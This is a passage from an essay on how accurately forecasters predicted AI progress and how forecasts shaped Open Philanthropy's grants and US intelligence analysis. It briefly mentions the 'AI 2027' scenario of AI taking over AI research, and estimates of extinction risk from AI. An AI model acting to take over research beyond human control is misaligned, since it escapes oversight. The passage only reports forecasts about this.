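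If A yields 40 units when the capability arrives, the threshold for choosing A falls to about 11%. A funder who relied on the superforecasters' forecast of 9.7% would still choose B, while one who relied on the experts' 24.6% would choose A and receive 40 units. For the Olympiad medal alone, even the experts' forecast of 8.6% would have been too low to justify A.

Forecasts that predict a capability too late do the most damage to work that must be finished before it arrives. This might include designing harder tests for AI systems, developing safeguards against misuse and training officials to deal with the consequences. A funder who expected the Olympiad medal in 2035 could reasonably have put much of this off for years. The climate forecasts could have led to the opposite mistake, such as paying too early for projects that need cheap hydrogen.

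Participants in the tournament also answered questions about the causes of AI progress. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with FRI, compares their answers with estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4%. They also expected slower improvement in algorithms, which lets developers get more out of the same computing power. Their range was 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten), and Epoch's was 0.21 to 0.65.

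These differences compound over five years. At the top of both superforecaster ranges, spending and algorithms together would multiply the effective computing power behind the largest model by about 17 (1.11⁵ × 10¹). At the bottom of both Epoch ranges, they would multiply it by about 48 (1.34⁵ × 10^1.05). These calculations leave out improvements in hardware, and Epoch's figures are themselves estimates. Still, a funder relying on the superforecasters would have prepared for weaker systems than one relying on Epoch.

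Open Philanthropy had its own reasons to be cautious about AI forecasts. It had commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of the 111 questions had clearly resolved by June 2023. Prieto (2023) reviewed the forecasts for the funder in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, in the same month that FRI published the XPT results. Prieto found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications.

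A forecast can underestimate the pace of AI progress and still point a funder in the right direction. XPT participants expected AI to get close to the maximum score on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and this forecast helped inspire an Open Philanthropy grant programme for harder benchmarks.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP, FRI's monthly panel, should eventually provide a better record. It includes experts, superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Its questions have covered work, medicine, energy, robotics and security as well as AI's technical abilities.

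Few of these questions have resolved, but some forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025, LEAP asked what the best AI system would score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

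This apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was measured on a test with only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved only one each but three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that AI systems had solved collectively.

Something similar happened in spring 2026, when LEAP asked how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model (FRI, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

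FRI's panel has raised its estimate of AI's likely impact by 2040. On a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 over nine months, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The median superforecaster now expects AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expects. A funder who had concluded from the XPT that superforecasters expect slower AI progress than experts would be wrong on this question.

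The answers can also be hard to interpret. One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each description as the best fit at the end of that year. FRI first presented the results as the probabilities of the three scenarios. Predicted vote shares are different from probabilities, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to vote for "rapid". After critics explained the problem, FRI corrected its report and the summary, *Introducing LEAP*.

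### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

People who expect AI to transform society soon have made different mistakes. At the end of 2024, a project called AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 responded. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' median forecasts for 2025 with the results.

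| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
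| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, were almost exactly right. The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting point. The three companies' annualised revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have produced only $19.2 billion.

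They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rating from medium to high, which it did. FRI's panel on AI and biological risk underestimated AI's abilities too.

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, came third in the survey. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. An official trying to anticipate AI's effects on jobs or taxes would probably care more about the revenue error.

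Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. So a year of results gave policymakers no good reason to prefer either group's view of the next decade. AI Digest has run another survey for 2026, which can't be fully scored until the year ends.

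Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and quickly becoming superhuman. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%.

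In October, Todd scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when those leaders promised something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

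Much of this evidence comes from benchmarks, which may not reflect what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure of task length with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times those of the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. If Naam is right, readers of a forecast that was too low on benchmark scores could still expect AI to replace researchers sooner than it will.

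### Whether it helps to record the mistakes

Rosenberg admits he has been "underwhelmed" by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict AI capabilities. He says both groups often underestimate these capabilities, though the evidence about AI's effects on society is less clear.

He argues this is still worth knowing. Governments will probably spend billions of dollars responding to AI's economic effects, and they tend to listen to economists, whom some AI researchers consider badly mistaken. If the economists' forecasts are on record, officials can find out whether to keep trusting them, whereas without a record the economists could later claim to have been roughly right. The same goes for people in AI safety who expect much more dramatic changes.

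A record of forecasting errors helps with later decisions, which is a good reason to collect forecasts but not the benefit funders originally hoped for. The funder who chose Programme B in 2022 has already lost the chance to prepare early. The record is also useful only if the errors are stable enough to correct. Doubling every forecast would have worked well for AI revenue in 2025 but badly for public concern, and superforecasters who have already raised their estimates may not need the same correction again.

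Rosenberg agrees that it would be much more useful to identify people whose forecasts decision-makers can trust. FRI is trying to find the "top AI forecasters" on LEAP and intends to see what they believe about other topics. Because a forecaster can come top by chance, FRI will need to pick the leaders on one set of questions and test them on another. Success at predicting benchmark scores also may not carry over to predicting laws, jobs or wars. Nardo (2026, *Forecasting alpha is running out*) argues that people with good records on AI became known for predicting technical progress, and that they have a worse record on politics and culture, which increasingly determine what happens with AI.

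### Risks that nobody can score yet

These results don't show whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is the better estimate of extinction risk from AI. FRI checked whether XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions correlated with their views about risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero.

There is also little historical evidence on whether anyone can forecast ten or more years ahead. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy studied past forecasts of that length in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019) and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to check, and the data needed to check the precise ones could be hard to find. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities and often had little incentive to be accurate. There was usually no forecast from a simple method, such as extending a trend, to compare theirs with,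 so nobody could tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult or obvious.

The XPT avoided several of these problems by asking precise questions, collecting probabilities and paying for good answers, but its long-range forecasts still take years to check. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will help show how accurate forecasts made eight years ahead were, though the forecasts for 2100 will still have 70 years to run.

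Nor would waiting until 2100 show which group was better at forecasting extinction risk. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it does not, the result will favour the superforecasters, who gave that outcome a 99.62% chance, over the experts, who gave it 97%. But the ratio is only 1.03 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's opinion of either group. A funder making a decision about extinction risk therefore has to judge the forecasters' arguments as well as their records.

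### Forecasts made by AI

AI systems now produce forecasts too, at a small fraction of the cost of a human panel. FRI compares them with superforecasters on a continuing test called ForecastBench. Some of its questions come from regularly updated data such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

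One weakness of the comparison is that FRI last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) also objects that forecasters are told the current market price. Of the 527 entrants, human and AI, 442 scored worse than that price, and none reliably beat it. A system could therefore match superforecasters on these questions largely by staying close to the market, which would not help an official whose question has no market.

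Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving the same questions to ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead has shrunk to 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so anyone using AI forecasts needs to know which systems are accurate.

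Bots have also done well in an open contest, the Metaculus Cup. A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville doubted that AI could compete with the best human forecasters. By 20 August 2026, a bot was leading the cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AFP later reported that AI systems had finished first and second.

These results cover general questions about politics, economics and other news. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that AI progress is an exception, because both AI systems and the best human forecasters have underestimated it. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. These underestimates matter to AI funders in particular,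 because Alexander thinks that people in AI safety would be much quicker than politicians to use automated forecasts in their decisions.

About a year before Alexander wrote, FRI found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. The experts he consulted thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

If AI models catch up with human forecasters, they could make much more detailed policy forecasts than people can. Separating a law's effect from ten other yes-or-no factors would require forecasts for more than a thousand combinations of circumstances, which is too many for a human panel but not for a computer. FRI is testing whether such forecasts are right in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, where researchers can return to a saved game, change a single decision and replay it to see what would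 have happened. It is not yet clear how well success in the game would carry over to real policies.

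## Forecasts in grantmakers' decisions

Grantmakers should be easier to influence with forecasts than ministers or legislators. A handful of people can approve a grant without a vote, and Open Philanthropy's staff were used to thinking in probabilities and had paid for many of the forecasts themselves. The best public example of a forecast affecting a decision also comes from Open Philanthropy, and involves a request for proposals (RFP), a funder's public call for projects of a particular kind.

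### From a tournament to a $25 million programme

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June to October 2022 | FRI runs the XPT |
| April and May 2023 | FRI runs the adversarial collaboration with Open Philanthropy's money |
| Summer 2023 | FRI publishes the XPT results, and Ajeya Cotra drafts an RFP at Open Philanthropy |
| September 2023 | Cotra surveys people in AI safety on whether the RFP would do harm |
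| November 2023 | Open Philanthropy publishes a benchmark RFP and a broader companion RFP |
| May 2024 | The companion RFP closes after $2 million in grants |
| July 2024 | The benchmark RFP closes after $25 million in grants |

Cotra (2023) explained in *Two New Requests for Proposals* that Open Philanthropy wanted to know how close AI agents were to doing important real-world work. An agent is a system built from a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Most benchmarks at the time tested only whether a chatbot could answer self-contained questions. Open Philanthropy expected to pay $300,000 to $3 million per project for tests based on real professional tasks, and wanted the hardest tasks to take a human expert at least a few hours.

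Cotra, who wrote most of the RFP, used the XPT to explain why the existing tests were not good enough. She argued that people with different intuitions draw different conclusions from the same limited evidence, and that debate rarely brings them together. As an example, she noted in a footnote that XPT participants had broadly agreed on how fast benchmark scores would rise but still disagreed about the risk. In another footnote, she wrote that sceptical and worried experts had made the same forecasts for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. She also cited the adversarial collaboration there, which FRI had not yet published, as preliminary evidence that harder and more realistic tests could change people's minds.

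A test cannot settle an argument between two sides that expect the same result. If a worried expert and a sceptic both see a 60% chance that AI will reach some score in mathematics, neither will have predicted the result better than the other, whatever happens. Suppose instead that the worried expert sees a 40% chance that an agent will pass a much harder test, and the sceptic sees a 2% chance. If the agent passes, an onlooker should multiply the odds in favour of the worried expert's view by 20, because a pass is 20 times as likely on that view. If it fails, the onlooker should lower those odds by about two-fifths, because a fail is 60% likely on the worried expert's view and 98% likely on the sceptic's.

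Cotra therefore drew on a pattern of disagreement in the XPT, and she did not need any of its probabilities to be right. But both experts and superforecasters turned out to have underestimated the MATH and MMLU scores. If the RFP had depended on when AI would reach a certain score, these errors could have misdirected it.

The footnotes prove only that Cotra cited the tournament. In the discussion under *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Rosenberg says that the XPT "partially inspired" the RFP, and that people told FRI it had played a role in the RFP's conception and launch. He also says a second finding mattered, the forecast that AI would soon approach the maximum score on most existing benchmarks. Rosenberg heads the organisation that ran the tournament and his account is second-hand, but the footnotes make it more credible than most such accounts.

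No public document shows what Open Philanthropy would have written without the XPT. The clearest sign of influence is the RFP's standard for a good benchmark. A high score should make a sceptic much more open to the idea that agents could soon automate important professions or cause a catastrophe, and a low score should make a worried expert less worried for now. Such a benchmark would be a crux for both sides, and FRI had spent eight weeks that spring looking for cruxes for Open Philanthropy. There is strong evidence that FRI's work shaped the argument for the RFP, but weaker evidence that it shaped the decision to spend the money.

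### What else lay behind the RFP

Cotra gave other reasons too. Language models such as GPT-4 had improved surprisingly fast, and some experts expected agents to outperform human professionals at nearly all tasks within five to twenty years. Researchers on every side were already complaining about the benchmarks. Cotra also hoped that better tests would give policymakers a scientific consensus to base safety requirements on, and give everyone notice if agents were about to become dangerous.

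Cotra gave a slightly different account before the launch, in an email to 47 experienced people working on existential risk from AI, which is reproduced in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (Cotra, 2023). She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, because better measurements can attract investment and help developers improve their systems, but she thought two benefits outweighed this harm. Better measurements would convince people that powerful AI was coming soon, if that was true, and would make it possible to tie safety precautions to what AI systems could do. Her model was the testing that ARC Evals, the group that became METR, was already doing. She did not mention the XPT in the email.

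Cotra does not mention it either when she describes the launch in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. She presents the RFP there as an attempt to change how Open Philanthropy made grants. She had found that most of its decisions about technical AI safety between 2015 and 2022 depended mainly on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about the subject. She wanted to be able to explain why a particular line of research would help and to answer a sceptic's objections. The benchmark RFP was the narrowest and most thoroughly justified that Open Philanthropy had issued in technical AI safety.

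So Open Philanthropy would probably have funded harder tests of AI agents even without the XPT. The tournament may have brought the RFP forward, strengthened the case for it inside the organisation or pushed its author towards harder tasks. Any of these effects could matter a lot with $25 million at stake, but the XPT shouldn't get credit for the whole sum.

Cotra concedes that a sceptic of her approach could argue that, with far less effort per grant, she might have funded twice as much work across ten areas of AI safety. Those alternative grants are the right comparison for the RFP, but nobody has tried to evaluate them.

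Cotra's own survey bore more directly on the decision than the tournament did. She ran it before launching the project to find out whether a majority of informed people would want to stop it. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. But she asked them to ignore opportunity cost, so their answers could help her avoid a harmful project but not judge whether it was the best use of the money. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, was as confident that the RFP would do good as he ever was about AI strategy, but he still saw about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time.

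### What the grants paid for

The largest grants went to cybersecurity. Open Philanthropy gave $2,937,000 to a team at Stanford (*Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*) and $2,077,350 to one at New York University (*New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*), both to test how well agents could carry out cyber operations.

Open Philanthropy also made grants to forecasting organisations under the RFP. It gave Metaculus $532,400 for tournaments comparing language models with human forecasters, and FRI $100,000 to work with Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory on a forecasting benchmark for language models. Together these grants make up about 2.5% of the $25 million. Both were for measuring how well AI can forecast, and another tournament like the XPT would have been ineligible.

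Open Philanthropy's companion *Request for Proposals*, for studying and forecasting the effects of language models, listed the XPT as an example of a project that might deserve a grant. Open Philanthropy was especially interested in forecasts of real-world effects conditional on AI's scores on particular benchmarks. One of the resulting grants paid for an expert panel on AI's capabilities and economic impact, a description that fits LEAP. The XPT therefore probably helped create demand for its successors as well as for benchmarks.

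According to Coefficient Giving, the British and American AI safety institutes used two of the new benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Cybench, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. LAB-Bench covers laboratory skills in biology, such as designing protocols. The chain of events from the XPT to these tests is unusually long and well documented for a forecasting project, but it does not show that any company delayed a model, or that any official changed a rule, because of a score.

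XPT participants were right to expect AI to saturate the benchmarks of 2022, and the harder benchmarks that replaced them soon became too easy as well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat humans in two of the five LAB-Bench categories, and the best score on Cybench more than doubled during 2025. In early 2025 the funder opened another RFP because it urgently needed more demanding tests, preferably with tasks that take world-class experts days.

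The main hope behind the RFP was that sceptics and worried experts would come to agree. The 2025 RFP still began from the observation that experts disagree significantly about what language models will be able to do. This was an early test, since some of the benchmarks were unfinished. But the adversarial collaboration had already given reason to keep hopes modest, because resolving even one of its strongest cruxes would have closed very little of the gap between the two sides.

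Nate Soares, one of the people Cotra surveyed, doubted that anyone had a workable plan for what to do on learning that AI had become dangerous, and feared that the tests would create a false sense of security. If he is right, the benchmark results are of little use for policy decisions. Cotra would answer that precautions tied to test results are such a plan. By 2025, 16 AI companies had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and the new RFP cited these as part of a growing interest in such precautions.

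Another criticism concerns the risk that Cotra had asked about. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* points out that Graham Neubig, a researcher connected with one of the grants, had co-founded a company that builds AI agents for software development. Open Philanthropy had excluded projects mainly intended to design better agents, but it accepted that researchers might improve agents a little while testing them. If the grants did speed up dangerous AI, the XPT's influence on them would count against forecasting.

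The funder used forecasts in a similar way in 2025. In a footnote to the new RFP, it noted that machine learning experts surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2048 for AI being able to do every task, but 2120 for the full automation of every occupation. The 72-year gap was useful as a sign of how unsettled expert opinion was, and nobody planning grants had to decide which estimate was better.

### Staff predictions about their own grants

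Open Philanthropy's staff also made forecasts much closer to their daily decisions. When they recommended a grant, they could add predictions to the internal write-up, such as a 70% chance that the recipient would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. After Open Philanthropy approved the grant, the predictions went into a database. Whoever made them later marked them true or false, usually when the grant came up for renewal.

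*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by 16 March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 of them true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, only a little better than the 0.250 that always predicting 50% would score.

The predictions were well calibrated over most of the range, but only slightly more than half of those made with more than 90% confidence came true. Prieto advised the typical grantmaker to be less bold when almost certain. But that group had only eight scored predictions, compared with at least 40 in every other group, so the size of the error is very uncertain.

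The staff's main weakness was telling apart the events that would happen from those that would not. A Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = unavoidable uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

About half of the predicted events happened, which makes the first part of the score 0.25. Prieto put discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that do happen, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. The total was 0.217, so the calibration error must have been about 0.004, and perfect calibration would hardly have improved the score. Better discrimination would have required more research, and staff typically spent seconds or minutes on a prediction. Prieto was unsure whether more research would be worth their time.

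Grantmakers compare better with other forecasters than it might seem. Untrained participants in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournament, scored about 0.21, though they answered different questions, and grantmakers choose their own. That choice may also explain why Open Philanthropy's longer-range predictions were about as accurate as its short-range ones, since staff might have avoided distant events that looked too hard to predict.

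The figures are less reliable because grantmakers scored their own predictions, and they may give ambiguous ones the benefit of the doubt without meaning to. The problem is worse for predictions about the funder's own later judgement, such as one that gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. The scored predictions are also not a random sample, because 487 predictions were overdue for scoring and many of those were waiting for a renewal decision.

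A reader asked Prieto how the predictions affected grantmaking, and suggested that staff might exaggerate their confidence to win support for a grant. Prieto was not sure and deferred to the people who made the decisions, but thought they treated the predictions as just one piece of evidence. Staff could see their own calibration records, which Prieto hoped they would find useful. When Tereick introduced the forecasting programme in January 2024, Tereick still cited Prieto's 2022 analysis as the example of what Open Philanthropy had published about its internal forecasts.

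The system's design makes its influence hard to measure. The staff member recommending a grant wrote the forecasts at the same time as the recommendation. The database covers only approved grants, so it can't show whether low forecasts led Open Philanthropy to turn down any proposals. A prediction that a recipient will hire three people by June also doesn't include an estimate of how many it would have hired without the grant. A funder could learn more by asking a colleague to forecast the key outcome with and without the grant before the decision, and by recording the probability at which the recommendation would change.

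Even so, the predictions may help grantmakers in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. Someone who has to write down what success would look like may notice that the proposal is vague, and a record of missed milestones is useful when the recipient asks for more funding. Open Philanthropy gave learning from past predictions as a main reason for the practice. That benefit comes from making and reviewing forecasts, so grantmakers would get it even if their Brier scores were mediocre.

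### Research on AI timelines

Supporters of forecasting often cite a much bigger example, research on AI timelines, which estimates when AI will reach some level of ability, such as being able to do most human work. One commenter on Tereick's announcement guessed, without giving figures, that this research had shifted more altruistic money in the previous few years than any other.

Nobody has produced records of what donors planned to do before they read the research on AI timelines, and many of them also tried ChatGPT, read the news and talked to AI researchers, so the effect of the research is hard to isolate. It could plausibly have influenced them, because donors who expect powerful AI in ten years have much more reason to spend on AI safety now than donors who expect it in a hundred. Rosenberg adds that timelines also affect careers, since 80,000 Hours uses them in its advice.

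Much of the influential work was also very different from a tournament. Open Philanthropy's best-known contribution was Cotra's long 2020 report, usually called "biological anchors". She used comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the world, then projected when someone would be able to afford it. Her median estimate was about 30 years away. The report presented one person's model. Readers could examine its parts and rerun it with their own assumptions, but nobody would be able to score its forecast for decades.

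Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thinks the report influenced funding for the worse. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he argues that Open Philanthropy's funding followed two mistaken beliefs, that powerful AI was about 30 years away and that the chance of it ending in ruin was below 10%. He recalls staff telling him that such views would determine MIRI's chances of getting a grant. He also asked anyone with contrary evidence to come forward.

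A researcher who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy accepted Yudkowsky's description of what the funder believed in 2020, but thought those beliefs had made little difference to its grants for technical research. People who are unsure whether powerful AI will come early or late usually prefer to prepare for it coming early, because their work can make the most difference then. The researcher also recalled asking someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion and getting no answer, because the funder did not want the people it supported to adopt its views.

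Decision thresholds help explain how a famous forecast could have so little effect on grants. Suppose a funder will pay for AI safety research if there is at least a 10% chance of powerful AI within about 15 years. Yudkowsky himself mentions that Open Philanthropy's side conceded a 10% chance by 2036. The funder would make the same grants whether the median forecast was 2050 or 2035.

Cotra similarly recalls that Open Philanthropy chose technical safety grants based mostly on the strength of the researcher. Neither account rules out an effect of timelines research on the total budget for AI, or on grants for public communication, which the researcher who answered Yudkowsky said they knew nothing about. Timelines research may have helped decide how much money went to AI safety while having almost no effect on who received it.

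Demand for the research also depended heavily on one reader, Holden Karnofsky, who ran the AI team. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that he had wanted to understand timelines in depth and argued with her about the substance of her work. She thinks that under different leaders, Open Philanthropy would probably have paid another organisation to think about such questions. The leadership's demand for this kind of research declined after Karnofsky left. A long report by a decision-maker's colleague has an advantage that few tournaments can match, but that advantage can disappear when the decision-maker leaves.

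Tournaments have had some influence on the same debate. Tereick wrote that the XPT "certainly affected the personal beliefs" of some people in effective altruism, and through those beliefs, where money and careers went. A critic in the same discussion thought this very unlikely. Superforecasters were much less worried about existential risk than most people in the movement, but the critic saw no sign that the movement's spending had changed as a result.

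Both could be right if a few individuals changed their minds and the large funders did not. The funders may also have had good reason not to, given how far the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. Ignoring a forecast can be sensible, but a tournament's backers cannot count that as impact unless the funder had considered changing course.

### Contests and commissioned forecasts

In 2023 Open Philanthropy also held an essay contest to test its views on AI. Schukraft, who was involved in both the contest and the adversarial collaboration, hoped the collaboration would produce a "consensus of cruxes" to guide the funder's response to new developments. It did not, because the worried participants and the sceptics had different cruxes. The collaboration still seems to have been useful, since it influenced the benchmark RFP.

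The contest's effect is harder to determine. Open Philanthropy judged the essays, which were meant to change its own views. A winning essay could be original and well argued without changing the funder's probabilities. To show an effect, staff would need to publish their estimates from before and after reading the entries, along with any grants they then reconsidered. Schukraft's comments were made during the contest and describe its purpose, so they are not evidence that it worked.

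Open Philanthropy has also paid for forecasts on its own questions. Its staff confirmed in 2024 that it had made past forecasting grants partly to inform its own decisions. Tereick's team also arranged forecasts for colleagues. Rosenberg says FRI has completed research that Coefficient Giving commissioned directly to inform its grantmaking, but he does not name a grant that the research changed.

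One supporter of forecasting argued that a funder would not keep paying for answers to its own questions unless they were useful. That is a reasonable inference, but Open Philanthropy also wanted to support forecasting as a field, so it might have bought forecasts it did not strictly need. Lifland, a professional forecaster who has worked on AI forecasting projects, took part in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI with a large prize pool. He thought it had attracted few forecasters and guessed that it had significantly improved almost no important decisions. He was guessing, but he had no obvious reason to belittle the tournament.

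### Cultured meat and other funders

The most promising example outside AI concerns cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. A commenter defending forecasting against Abramovitch said that research by Open Philanthropy and others into the difficulty of producing it had plausibly improved how millions of dollars were allocated. Donors who had expected cultured meat to replace farming soon could move their money to alternatives such as campaigns against cages for hens.

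A forecast could be valuable here because the donor has a clear alternative. But the commenter named no grant and said only that the effect was plausible. Another participant, who was organising a workshop to collect new forecasts on the subject, doubted whether the earlier work had moved people in the right direction. If cultured meat proves easier to make than the researchers thought, shifting the money will have been a mistake.

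Nobody in that discussion cited a case where a commissioned forecast had changed a grant by GiveWell, Founders Pledge or Longview, three other funders linked to effective altruism. The defenders of forecasting had strong reason to mention one. Funders seldom publish their deliberations, so such cases may exist, but the search found no named grant.

A Founders Pledge staff member explained what the organisation hopes to gain from its forecasting grants. This person investigated the most recent large grant, which helped an international security think tank set up its own forecasting practice. Almost everyone interviewed valued the work that goes into forecasts, such as writing useful questions, bringing disagreements into the open and breaking an argument into parts, and saw good forecasts as a by-product. The staff member, who is a superforecaster, knew of no important institution that would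 act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. This person thought that paying for more precision was probably not worthwhile.

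## Forecasts inside government: US intelligence, Czech ministries and disaster aid

Governments have run forecasting platforms far larger than anything a foundation has used for its own grants. The US intelligence agencies ran one of the largest for ten years. Its forecasts were probably better than the agencies' ordinary reports, but analysts hardly ever cited them.

### The intelligence agencies' prediction market

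In 2010, IARPA and the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, opened a prediction market on the agencies' classified network. Participants traded on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date, using points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts.

*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) examines why they had so little effect. One interviewee estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market 10 to 20 times in its whole existence, which is one citation for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts.

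That is one person's estimate, and citations may understate the market's influence. An analyst could have looked at the market price and toned down a draft without mentioning it. The same interviewee said the agencies' rules for documenting sources made the market awkward to cite. But the study describes no decision that the market changed.

The market also never had an agency permanently responsible for it. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the agencies, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA exists to develop new methods, and its leaders decided that running a finished system was outside its mandate. Funding ran out in 2020.

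From 2010 to 2015, IARPA also paid for the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, the tournament that produced the first superforecasters. ACE used prediction polls, in which people state their probabilities directly instead of trading. Several research teams competed to produce the most accurate crowd forecasts, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained volunteers to resist common biases and to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened). It also put them into teams and gave the best forecasters more weight when combining their answers.

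The tournament ran for four years and covered about 500 questions. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* quotes the project's own figures, according to which its best forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of the rival teams and about 34% more accurate than those of intelligence analysts who had access to secret information and traded on a prediction market. The agencies circulated the project's training material, but none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include prediction-poll forecasts in a finished report.

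### Was the market really more accurate?

If the market was no better than the reports, the analysts who ignored it did no harm. The two are hard to compare because intelligence reports rarely contain numbers. They use phrases such as "we cannot rule out", which can't be scored.

In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) defend their earlier comparison of a market's forecasts with those implied by written reports. They had asked five experienced analysts to read 41 reports and write down the probabilities the reports implied for 99 precise questions drawn from them. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points away from the outcome, and the probabilities the analysts inferred from the reports were 42 points away.

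A critic of the study objected that the analysts had read their own opinions into the reports. Their personal forecasts correlated strongly with the forecasts they attributed to the reports. A reanalysis also found no significant difference in accuracy between the market and the personal forecasts of the five analysts, who had worked alone.

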